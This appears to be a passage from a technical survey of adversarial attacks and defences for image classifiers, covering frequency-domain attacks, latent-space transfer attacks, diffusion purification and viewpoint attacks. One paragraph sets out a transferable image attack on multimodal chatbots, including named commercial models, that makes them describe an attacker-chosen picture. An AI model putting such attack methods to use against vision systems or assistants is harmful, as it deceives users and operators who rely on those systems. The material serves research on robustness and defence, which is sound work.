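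The low-frequency mask consistently beat the other masks, so the smaller search space alone did not explain its success. Against the defended networks it also beat the attack with no mask, by wide margins where the defence used preprocessing. Under low-frequency attack, the denoiser that had won the competition added no protection to the network behind it, and the defended networks were roughly as easy to fool as the undefended NasNet. The mask did not help against NasNet or help examples transfer between undefended networks. The defences had therefore mostly removed weaknesses outside the low frequencies.

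The result did not hold for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which misclassified 12.9% of clean images. At a limit of 8/255, the attack fooled it on 54.6% of images with all 32 × 32 frequencies, 46.4% with 16 × 16 and 26.5% with 4 × 4. Sharma and colleagues think low-frequency attacks did worse here because such small images lack a rich range of frequencies. The training also differed. The CIFAR-10 network had trained on multi-step PGD and the ImageNet defences on one-step attacks, so one-step training may partly explain why the ImageNet defences failed at low frequencies.

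The low-frequency changes were also easier to see. At a limit of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could not see the changes made without a mask but could see those confined to 128 × 128 frequencies or fewer. A picture of a standing woman still showed a standing woman, so its class had not changed. They judged visibility themselves from sample pictures, without a panel of observers. The result is still a problem for L∞ as a measure of visibility, since two changes with the same limit differed in visibility only because of their frequencies.

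The same ideas appear in attacks on chatbots that accept pictures. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, alter a source photograph so that the victim describes a different, chosen target photograph. The attack keeps an L∞ limit of 16/255 and uses three open image encoders as surrogates. Each encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a list of features for each. The attack uses frequencies twice:

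- It applies a DCT along the sequence of patches and matches the strongest high-frequency components of the features to those of the target photograph. These frequencies describe how the features vary from patch to patch, not fine detail in the pixels.
- Before each update, it multiplies every frequency of the pixel gradient by $(1-\rho)^p$, where $\rho$ runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. This weakens fine patterns, which Yuan and colleagues regard as peculiar to the surrogates.

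They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. An attack counted as a success if another language model judged the attacked model's captions for the altered and target pictures sufficiently similar. The success rate was higher than that of the best earlier attack by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains on OpenAI's and Google's models were smaller.

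This seems to conflict with the finding that low frequencies do not help transfer between undefended networks. But the two attacks differ in many ways, and the new one weakens high frequencies instead of removing them. Its main reported gains also combine both uses of frequency, so they do not measure the effect of filtering the gradient alone. Yuan and colleagues want pictures that look the same as the originals, but they use the same limit at which Sharma and colleagues could see low-frequency changes.

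### AdvDrop

Most attacks add a faint pattern to the picture. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, tried to fool classifiers by removing detail instead. AdvDrop works like JPEG compression with a table of step sizes chosen to cause an error. It cuts the picture into 8 × 8 blocks, applies the DCT, rounds the coefficients and converts them back to pixels. All the step sizes start at 1, so the first rounding changes almost nothing. The attacker then solves

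$$\min_{q}\ L_{\text{adv}}(x',y)\quad\text{with}\quad x'=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(Q(\mathrm{DCT}(x),q)\big),\qquad \|q-1\|_\infty<\varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ is the rounding and $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the victim's error becomes more likely. Each iteration changes every step size by 1 in the direction that the gradient favours.

Ordinary rounding gives the attacker no useful gradient because its graph is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps. AdvDrop replaces the stairs with smooth slopes and makes them steeper as the attack proceeds, so the final result is almost the same as true rounding. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time with the smooth slopes, 65.2% with an older approximation and 5.0% with plain rounding.

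Duan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly.

| Limit ε on the step sizes | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.55% | 97.20% |
| 60 | 99.85% | 99.45% |
| 100 | 100.00% | 99.95% |

Here ε limits the quantization table, which also puts a loose limit on how much the picture can change. Rounding moves a coefficient by at most half a step. With steps of about 60, each coefficient can move by up to 30, so a block of 64 coefficients can move by up to 8 × 30 = 240 in L2, or 30 grey levels per pixel on average. Real pictures change far less because most of their coefficients are small before rounding.

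The altered pictures have less detail and fewer colours, and at ε = 100 their files were 36% smaller on average. Duan and colleagues measured quality with LPIPS and did not collect human ratings. By that measure, AdvDrop's pictures were closer to their originals than PGD's were. The sample pictures gradually lose detail as ε grows, which suggests that a good LPIPS score at a small ε is weak evidence of quality at ε = 100.

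Removing detail indiscriminately does much less damage. When Duan and colleagues deleted all the high frequencies, the network still classified 86.5% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy was 84.4% without the middle frequencies and 30.0% without the low ones. AdvDrop also removes mostly high frequencies, but it selects them for their effect on the attacked network. It tends to remove them from textured areas, which are not always the areas the network relies on. In a picture of a penguin, the network relied mainly on the head, but AdvDrop removed most of its detail from the feathers on the body.

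A successor, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), removes information about the original class and adds information from a picture of the target class. The resulting image may no longer show the original class, as can also happen when a diffusion model is guided towards a wrong class.

### SSAH

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SSAH, an attack that leaves the coarse picture alone. The first of its two parts works on the features that the network computes just before its final layer. It makes the altered picture's features less like those of the original and more like those of the least similar picture in the same batch, so the attacker doesn't need a label for the picture.

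The second part confines the change to fine detail. Let $\phi(x)$ be the picture rebuilt from the Haar averages alone, without the differences. Every 2 × 2 square in it has a single value, the average of the original four pixels. SSAH adds to its loss the penalty

$$\lambda\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1.$$

Raising all four pixels of a square by 3 grey levels raises their average by 3 and adds a penalty of λ × 4 × 3 = 12λ. Raising two pixels by 3 and lowering the other two by 3 leaves the average unchanged and adds no penalty. Luo and colleagues expected people to miss such changes along edges and in busy textures, where neighbouring pixels already differ. The changes would be easier to see in a smooth sky.

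The penalty discourages coarse changes but does not forbid them, and nothing limits the size of a fine change. The changes were still tiny on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the victim. Luo and colleagues seem to report squared L2 distances, because the value they give for a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 is too large to be a plain L2 distance. The table below shows the square roots. Its last column divides the squared change in $\phi(x)$ by the squared change in the whole image.

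| Attack | Success | L∞ | L2, approximately | FID | Share of the change in the coarse part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 0.03 | 7.4 | 45.5 | 32% |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 0.06 | 3.9 | 11.3 | 38% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.27% | 0.04 | 1.2 | 12.1 | 44% |
| SSAH without the penalty | 98.56% | 0.01 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 45% |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 0.01 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 3% |

The FIDs measure the distance between the altered pictures and their originals, so unaltered pictures would score 0. These FIDs are not comparable with those of the diffusion attacks, which were computed against a different reference set.

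The comparison is unfair to PGD, which uses its whole budget even when a smaller change would work. Carlini and Wagner's attack is a fairer baseline because it is also designed to keep the change small. Its L2 distance is about the same as SSAH's, but its FID is three times as high. Most of SSAH's advantage comes from attacking the features, as the row without the penalty shows. The penalty itself moves nearly all of the remaining change into fine detail and lowers the success rate by about half a percentage point.

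An L∞ of 0.01 is two or three grey levels, so although SSAH is an unrestricted attack, its typical image lies well inside the usual ε-ball, where defences built for small norms should apply. When Luo and colleagues tested SSAH against defences, they added an L∞ limit of 8/255. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained with feature scattering, fell from 89.98% to 60.43%. Another, trained with TRADES, fell only from 84.92% to about 79%. PGD with the same limit had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by more than 40 points. The networks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that SSAH is a weak attack on a well-trained defence.

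### Are adversarial changes high-frequency?

SSAH and many defences rely on the common belief that adversarial changes consist mainly of high frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested this belief in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by running PGD on CIFAR-10 networks and averaging the frequencies of the successful changes. They used the Fourier transform, a relative of the DCT.

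For an ordinary network, the changes were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Yin and colleagues also describe them as more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are. These descriptions can both be true because photographs have most of their strength in low frequencies, so an even spread puts a larger share in high frequencies than a photograph does. The figures from Luo and colleagues fit this explanation. PGD put 32% of its squared change in the low-frequency Haar averages, compared with about 25% expected from random noise, since these averages make up a quarter of all the wavelet coefficients.

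For an adversarially trained network, the changes moved to low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) also reports a shift toward low frequencies on ImageNet.

A network can also be weak at frequencies that PGD uses less when it is free to choose. Yin and colleagues therefore added one wave at a time to the test pictures, always with the same L2 norm. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the very lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Because fog is a low-frequency change, accuracy on artificially foggy pictures also fell, from 90.0% to 72.6%.

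Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, asked which frequencies in a finished attack cause errors. They removed the high frequencies from attacked images, restored them a few at a time, and measured accuracy at each stage. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to around 40% as the image became clearer, then fell to zero as the attack's higher frequencies returned. With only the lowest frequencies present, accuracy was almost the same on attacked and clean images, so the errors came from the middle and high frequencies.

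Vision transformers, by contrast, already scored 10 to 20 points lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones when only the lowest frequencies were present, and most of the harm came from low and middle frequencies. The same was true of adversarially trained convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues confirmed the result for adversarial training by exchanging frequencies between attacked and clean versions of the same picture.

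Chen and colleagues also report that attacked and clean pictures differ mainly at high frequencies. This seems to contradict the even spread that Yin and colleagues found, but the two groups use different measures. Chen and colleagues plot the ratio of the two spectra, and an evenly spread change produces the largest ratio at the frequencies where the photograph is weakest.

The common belief is thus roughly right about the damage that standard attacks do to ordinary convolutional networks, but wrong for transformers and for adversarially trained networks, which include the strongest defences. It is also wrong about what an attacker could do, because Guo and colleagues fooled an ordinary network on every image using 2,352 low frequencies.

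### JPEG compression and other filters

Researchers have several times proposed JPEG compression as a simple defence against fine-grained attacks, since it removes fine detail. Yin and colleagues explain that it should not be expected to work against an attacker who adapts, because compression leaves the low frequencies in place. The network is vulnerable at nearly all of those too, so the attacker can search for perturbations there.

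Guo and colleagues put JPEG compression at quality 75 in front of ResNet-50 and, in a separate test, reduced each colour channel to eight levels. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either filter. The low-frequency version got past both without using any information about which filter was present, and after 30,000 queries it had reduced the average change to an L2 distance of about 12.

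AdvDrop poses a different problem for filters, because a filter that removes detail cannot restore what is missing. Duan and colleagues tried median smoothing, reduced colour depth, JPEG compression and a method that moves pixels around and then denoises. AdvDrop still succeeded on 80% to 96% of the pictures, compared with 63% to 91% for PGD, though the attacks ran under unequal limits, with AdvDrop at its loosest setting and PGD at 4/255. JPEG compression corrected fewer than 30% of AdvDrop's pictures at every quality setting they tried.

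Adversarial training held AdvDrop's success rate to 44.5%, but this figure is a poor measure of resistance to AdvDrop. The examples were generated against an ordinary network, and every other attack in the comparison had a success rate between 41.6% and 43.0%. Such similar rates for such different attacks suggest that the defended network would have misclassified many of these images without any attack.

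Filters also reduce accuracy on clean pictures. In tests by Yin and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 96.3% to an average of 80.1%. Training can recover much of this loss, as a network they trained on blurred pictures reached 92.4%. A network trained for the filter would therefore probably exceed the 40% peak that Chen and colleagues found. Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, accept that deleting fine detail harms clean accuracy, so they instead train a network to repair the picture from its pixels and wavelet coefficients, then retrain the classifier on the repaired pictures. They report large gains, but only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of small clothing pictures. Their design still relies on the observation that attacks mostly damage high frequencies.

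Sharma and colleagues suggest that a classifier that relies on low frequencies might be safe from changes people cannot see, even without adversarial training. This assumes that low-frequency changes are visible. They were visible at 16/255, but Guo and colleagues found much smaller ones, at an L2 distance of about 3.2, that they could not see and that still fooled ResNet-50.

Training on low-frequency noise is not a reliable remedy either. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the image's content.

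### A wavelet defence against patches and patterned clothing

Some attackers do not need to hide the change. A person can hold up a printed patch or wear a patterned shirt to avoid detection by a camera system. Filters that remove faint noise leave such patterns mostly intact because they have large blocks of colour.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use frequencies to find adversarial patches and fabrics, which they noticed have much stronger wavelet differences than ordinary parts of a photograph at nearly every scale. Their defence computes Haar differences at up to three scales and blurs the areas where these exceed a threshold. A person far from the camera occupies few pixels, so too coarse a scale could blur the whole figure. The defence therefore runs the detector on several versions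 of the picture, each masked using a different number of scales, and merges the results.

An attacker who knows this can design a fainter pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair the mask with a detector adversarially trained against small L∞ changes. They tested the combination against attackers with full access to the system. They measured average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100.

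| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With a JPEG-type filter | With the wavelet mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.96 | 89.92 | 96.12 |
| Patch on cardboard | 55.46 | 52.59 | 88.00 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.59 | 8.04 | 62.04 |
| Repeating fabric pattern | 29.08 | 25.98 | 70.08 |
| Camouflage clothing | 39.59 | 39.17 | 54.64 |
| Average of these and two faint-noise attacks | 53.57 | 49.07 | 77.11 |

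The JPEG-type filter lowered the score in every row. The mask raised the average by 23.5 points, with all the gain coming against the visible patterns. Against the two faint-noise attacks, adversarial training alone scored above 93, and adding the mask made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two parts together rule out a successful attack, but they prove only that a small pixel change produces small wavelet differences. The defence needs the converse, that small wavelet differences imply a small pixel change, which is false. A broad patch of even colour has no wavelet differences inside it, however far its colour is from what it covers, and a slow gradient has very small ones.

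The experiments are more reassuring than the proof. One adaptive attack penalised large wavelet differences but allowed strong colours, so it could have found smooth patterns of this kind. The score for the cardboard patch was still 88.00 under this attack. The camouflage clothing, whose four fixed colours keep its wavelet differences low, was the hardest case for the mask.

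## A latent-space attack measured in frequency space

In a frequency attack, the attacker chooses which wave patterns to change, whereas in a latent attack they depend on a generative model. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) connects the two approaches by searching the latent space of Stable Diffusion for a misclassified picture, then measuring which frequencies of the photograph have changed. The paper argues that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns latent changes into smooth, coarse pixel changes, and that these transfer well to other networks and survive attempts to clean the picture. The attack also has a pixel limit of 16/255, but enforces it only by penalising larger changes during the search.

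### Searching through the autoencoder

The attack uses Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, without the noise, denoising steps or text prompt that the diffusion attacks use. Zheng (2023) had already fooled classifiers this way in *Latent Magic*. Shaar and colleagues add random resizing, a pixel penalty and smoothing.

The encoder turns a 256 × 256 photograph $x$ into a latent grid $z_0$ of 32 × 32 cells. The attacker copies this grid to $z$ and changes the copy over 150 steps to raise

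$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}L\big(f(t_k(D(z))),y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ |D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $f$ the surrogate, $L$ the cross-entropy, $y$ the correct label and $n$ the number of pixel values. Each $t_k$ resizes the decoded picture to a random size between 224 and 288 pixels and crops it near the centre. The decoder's pictures are larger than the 224 × 224 input that most classifiers take, so the change has to still work after resizing by methods the attacker can't predict.

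The second term is the pixel penalty, with ε = 16/255 and λ = 10. Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty over a projection like PGD's because clipping the pixels and encoding the image again would disturb the latent structure. But the penalty is small compared with the increase in cross-entropy from a successful attack. If every pixel value exceeded the limit by 10 grey levels, the penalty would be 10 × 10/255 ≈ 0.39. The cross-entropy rises by the same amount when the surrogate's probability for the correct label falls by about a third, and a successful attack lowers that probability much further.

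Every tenth step, the attacker smooths the latent change $z-z_0$ by replacing each cell with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. A change of 1.0 in a single cell becomes about 0.62, with 0.08 passing to each of the four adjacent cells and 0.01 to each diagonal one. Each cell corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, so smoothing removes sudden jumps between neighbouring blocks. After the last step, the decoder produces the final image.

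### The spectrum of the change

For 100 images, Shaar and colleagues subtracted the original image from the attacked one, applied a Fourier transform to the difference and averaged the squared strength of all patterns with the same frequency. The Latent Transfer Attack's changes had more of their energy in the lowest frequencies than those of rival attacks, and their strength fell more steeply towards the highest frequencies. Maps of the changed pixels showed that its changes formed patches that followed the object, while pixel attacks left a fine texture over the whole image.

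The measurement also includes encoding and decoding error, which is unrelated to the attack. If the autoencoder loses mostly fine detail, as is likely, the attack's own contribution is even more low-frequency than it appears in the plots. Subtracting the unattacked reconstruction instead of the original image would have isolated that contribution.

The spectrum also does not show where the low frequencies come from. Shaar and colleagues attribute them to the decoder, but the smoothing also shifts the spectrum toward low frequencies, and they did not compare spectra with and without smoothing.

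### Transfer to other networks and through defences

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 89.9% of images, averaged over nine networks. That average includes ResNet-50 itself, where the success rate was 100%. The average for the eight unseen networks is 88.7%. The best rival, P2FA, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, averaged 83.4% over all nine. P2FA did better on the four unseen convolutional networks, with about 94% against 91%. The latent attack's advantage comes from the four transformer-based networks, where it averaged 86.5% and the best rival averaged 72.8%. This fits the low-frequency explanation, since Chen, Yang and colleagues had found that low and middle frequencies account for most of the harm that attacks do to vision transformers.

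Shaar and colleagues also tested the finished images on five defences without adapting the attack to any of them. Some of these defences make many errors anyway, so the success rates need a baseline. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, where they tested over a hundred transfer attacks, many of them on the same five types of defence, with a hard perturbation limit of 16/255. The table includes their results, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, for a plain iterative attack (essentially PGD without the random start) and for GRA, a much stronger gradient-based attack.

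| Defence | Plain attack, Wang and colleagues | GRA, Wang and colleagues | Best rival, Shaar and colleagues | Latent Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% | 46.5% | 57.6% |
| HGD, a trained denoiser | 5.9% | 73.6% | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| NRP, a trained purifier | 42.3% | 75.4% | 57.7% | 77.3% |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | 43.1% | 40.6% | 64.1% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 41.3% | 35.5% | 63.9% |

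The plain attack hardly transfers, fooling an ordinary vision transformer on only 7.5% of images. Its 39.7% success rate against the adversarially trained network is therefore probably close to that network's error rate on unattacked images. If so, the latent attack adds about 18 percentage points to the adversarially trained network's error rate, but about 55 points to the error rate of a network protected by the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

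The latent attack has a smaller lead over GRA, which Shaar and colleagues left out of their comparison. GRA reached 41.3% against DiffPure while staying within the pixel limit. The images and some test details differ, so small gaps mean little, particularly the two points for NRP. The gap of more than 20 points for DiffPure is probably real, although the two attacks changed the images by different amounts.

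### Checking the budget

Shaar and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of their pictures, which makes it possible to check the size of the changes. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change in the pixel values, on the scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-20\log_{10} r.$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If no value changes by more than 16/255, $r$ cannot exceed 16/255, so every picture has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB. The mean for pictures made on ResNet-50 is 22.26 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 19.7 grey levels, more than the limit of 16 on any single value.

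When the surrogate is VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the mean falls to 18.75 dB, or 29 grey levels. These images also have the highest success rates, 98.4% on average and 88.1% after purification with DiffPure.

Six of the seven competing attacks have PSNRs between 25.01 and 27.02 dB on ResNet-50. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 11 to 14 grey levels, which is consistent with a hard limit of 16. The latent attack's squared change is about three times P2FA's. DiffAttack, another latent attack, also exceeds the limit, at 23.31 dB or 17 levels. The perturbations are therefore not the same size as those of the hard-bounded attacks, even though the settings list 16/255.

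Part of the excess comes from the autoencoder. Encoding and decoding alone gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, a change of 12.8 grey levels, which is about as large as the pixel attacks' changes. If this error is independent of the change the attack adds, their squares add, and the attack contributes √(19.7² − 12.8²) ≈ 15 levels. That is still slightly more than the total change made by any of the six pixel-limited attacks.

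But size alone doesn't fool a classifier. The reconstructed photographs caused errors only 10.2% of the time, and the networks may make some of those errors on the originals too.

Zheng warned that attacks in this latent space rarely stay within an L_p limit, and gave the example of a barely visible edit with an L∞ of 0.82. He proposed measuring both the success and the visual damage of a latent attack relative to the autoencoder's reconstructions. They would be a fairer baseline here too.

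### What each part contributes

Shaar and colleagues ran the attack with different parts switched off, always using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table converts their PSNRs to grey levels. LPIPS is the feature-based distance from the original image.

| Version | Success | Root-mean-square change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode, no search | 10.2% | 12.8 | 0.118 |
| Latent search only | 96.8% | 25.9 | 0.369 |
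| Search with pixel penalty | 96.5% | 24.8 | 0.363 |
| Search with random resizing | 98.1% | 27.6 | 0.387 |
| Search with smoothing | 82.0% | 18.1 | 0.204 |
| Search with resizing and smoothing | 90.3% | 20.1 | 0.237 |
| Full attack | 89.9% | 19.7 | 0.235 |

The latent search is responsible for nearly all of the success. Random resizing adds only 1.3 points to the bare search, although Shaar and colleagues call it the main driver of transfer. It adds about 8 points once smoothing has weakened the attack.

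The pixel penalty has little effect, reducing the change in the full attack by less than half a grey level. Shaar and colleagues also varied the limit ε from 4/255 to 32/255, and the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. If ε were constraining the attack, this eightfold increase should have had a clear effect.

Smoothing has the largest effect on how the pictures look, but it lowers the success of the bare search by almost 15 points. This fits poorly with the low-frequency explanation, since smoothing should make the change coarser and coarse changes are supposed to transfer better. Widening the smoothing weights from a standard deviation of 0.3 cells to 1.2 also reduced the full attack's success from 97.8% to 82.3%. But smoothing also shrinks the change, from 25.9 to 18.1 grey levels, and the smaller size may outweigh any benefit from the lower frequencies. Size and success also rose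 together when the attacker took 200 steps instead of 50, and the pictures looked worse.

### Eight people look at the pictures

Shaar and colleagues showed eight people one picture at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. There were 50 clean photographs and 50 pictures from each of four attacks.

| Pictures | Judged original |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% |
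| GI-FGSM, a pixel attack | 19.2% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% |
| P2FA | 11.5% |

People noticed the latent attack about as often as GI-FGSM, an ordinary pixel attack, with a difference of one answer out of 400 judgements per attack. The latent attack's lower LPIPS score (0.235 against 0.323) would suggest that it is clearly harder to notice, so LPIPS is a poor guide to detection here. Eight people are too few for precise percentages, as Shaar and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap between 19% and 91.5% is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

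The attack fails the stricter definition of an unrestricted attack because people suspected most of the pictures. It may still meet the looser one, but people were not asked what the pictures showed. Their answers would matter most for the pictures made on VGG-16, which have the largest changes.

### Do low frequencies explain the success against purification?

There is good reason to expect coarse changes to survive purification. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that standard attacks distort a picture's high frequencies most, while the noise used in purification disturbs all frequencies. This noise drowns out a change spread thinly over many frequencies, but may not drown out one concentrated in a few.

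Suppose a purifier adds noise of 60 grey levels to each value, and an attack has changed the picture by a root-mean-square of 20. If the change is spread evenly over all frequencies, it is a third as strong as the noise at each one. If it lies entirely in the lowest sixteenth of the frequency coefficients, it is four times as strong there, at 80 levels, which exceeds the noise. The denoiser may then keep it as part of the scene. A change half as large would reach only 40 levels at the same frequencies and be lost in the noise. On this account, both the frequency and the size of a change matter, and the Latent Transfer Attack differs from competing pixel-based attacks in both.

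Its results therefore show that a large, mostly coarse change often survives DiffPure, even when the attacker ignores the purifier. They do not show how much of this is due to frequency. The changes may also survive because a generative model's decoder drew them, making them resemble real image content whatever their frequency. DiffAttack's images come from the same kind of decoder, and it did best of the rival attacks against DiffPure despite transferring poorly to undefended networks. To separate these causes, one could split each change into low and high frequencies, scale both parts to the same L2 norm and purify them separately. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with their frequency masks, at a fixed L∞ limit.

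In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked purifiers with full access to the system and deliberately used low-frequency changes. Their attack smooths the picture differently at each pixel and limits LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. The defence classified several purified copies of each picture and took a majority vote. On ImageNet, AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255 left DiffPure with 30% to 33% accuracy, depending on the classifier, and the low-frequency attack left it with 0%. This is stronger evidence that coarse changes can defeat purification. But Kassis and colleagues chose low frequencies partly because they permit larger changes, so the effects of size and frequency again can't be separated.

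A change can survive purification even when it stays within the norm limit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found DiffPure vulnerable to transfer attacks within its claimed limits, particularly those whose changes resemble image content. GRA's 41.3% also came from images with a hard limit on the size of the change.

Low frequency alone is also not enough for an attack to withstand purification. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) tests an attack that alters the amplitude and phase of Fourier components while keeping the L2 change small. Against two transformer-based networks, the changes were mainly in the middle and low frequencies, yet purification restored most of the lost accuracy. Purification also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 76.69% to 70.08%.

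Some newer purifiers also withstand the attack that defeated DiffPure. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) ran the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* on CIFAR-10. Standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0% accuracy, while purifiers that repeatedly adjust the picture to make it more plausible under the diffusion model kept about 85% to 90%. *TARO* also found that measured robustness is much too high when the attacker's gradient does not properly account for those adjustments.

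## Choosing a camera position that makes the classifier fail

In a viewpoint attack, the attacker searches for a camera position from which the classifier mislabels an unaltered object. The result is an ordinary photograph with no edits to notice, and its correct label is the object's true class.

Pixel norms are a poor measure of such an attack. Moving a black-white edge by one pixel already exceeds the usual limits, and a camera with a 50-degree view across 224 pixels shifts the scene by more than four pixels for every degree it turns. Researchers therefore limit the camera's angles and distances instead.

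### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, moved the object instead of the camera, which has much the same effect against a plain background. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, and rendered them for Inception-v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. The classifier correctly labelled 83.2% of the pictures taken from ordinary angles. They then rotated each object at random in every direction and moved it around the frame. For the median object, the classifier was right in 3.09% of these poses.

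The figure is low partly because the range of poses was wide. Some poses put the object much farther from the camera than the ordinary views did, so it looks small in the picture. Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to people, but they did not test whether people could recognise them.

They also found that turning an object by as little as 8° could cause an error. They started from random poses that the classifier happened to get right, so many were probably already close to ones it would get wrong. Small turns seem less likely to cause errors when the object starts upright. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) turned upright objects by 10° and had five newer networks choose between two labels. The networks were right on 91% to 100% of the pictures.

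The poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet, an older network, 99.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. Results from YOLOv3, a program that locates and labels objects, are more informative. YOLOv3 recognised 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence.

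Training on the adversarial poses mostly helped the network classify the objects it was trained on. AlexNet's error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 training objects, but only to 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes.

### Building a radiance field from photographs

Alcorn and colleagues needed a computer model of each object, which an attacker rarely has for a real bench or keyboard. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) builds such a model from photographs using a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that learns a single object or scene from about 100 pictures with known camera positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$, which is high inside solid matter and close to zero in empty air.

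To compute one pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight from the camera and samples points along it:

$$\hat C=\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i\,\big(1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}\big)\,c_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j\Big).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the distance between neighbouring points, and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets through everything in front of point $i$. Suppose a line of sight crosses thin haze with $\tau\delta=0.1$ and then meets a red surface with $\tau\delta=5$. The haze contributes about 10% of the pixel's colour and the surface 0.905 × 0.993 ≈ 90%. Anything behind the surface contributes less than 1%.

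Training adjusts the network until its renderings match the photographs, pixel by pixel. The renderer can then show the object from positions that no photograph covers. The attacker then keeps the field fixed and changes only the camera.

### Searching for a region of bad views

ViewFool describes the camera with six numbers, $v=[\psi,\theta,\phi,\Delta_x,\Delta_y,\Delta_z]$. The angle $\psi$ takes the camera all the way around the object, and $\theta$ tilts the picture by up to 30° either way. The angle $\phi$ changes the camera's height and ranges from 20° to 160°, with 90° apparently a level view. $\Delta_x$, $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_z$ shift the camera by up to 0.5, 1 and 0.5 units, from a starting distance of 4.

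The attacker does not look for the single worst position. They look for a probability distribution $p(v)$ over positions, nearly all of which should fool the classifier:

$$\max_{p(v)}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda\,H(p(v))\Big\},\qquad H(p(v))=-\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}[\log p(v)].$$

$R(v)$ is the image rendered from position $v$, $f$ is the classifier under attack, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the cross-entropy. $H$ is the entropy, which is larger for a broader distribution. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to the single view with the highest loss, because an average loss can never exceed the loss at that view.

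The distribution is a bell curve squeezed into the permitted ranges:

$$v=a\tanh(u)+b,\qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $b$ is the middle of each range and $a$ is half its width. For the height angle, $b$ is 90° and $a$ is 70°, so a draw of $u=-0.5$ gives 90° − 0.462 × 70° ≈ 58°. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no draw can leave the range. This makes the limit a hard one, unlike the penalties in several of the latent-space attacks.

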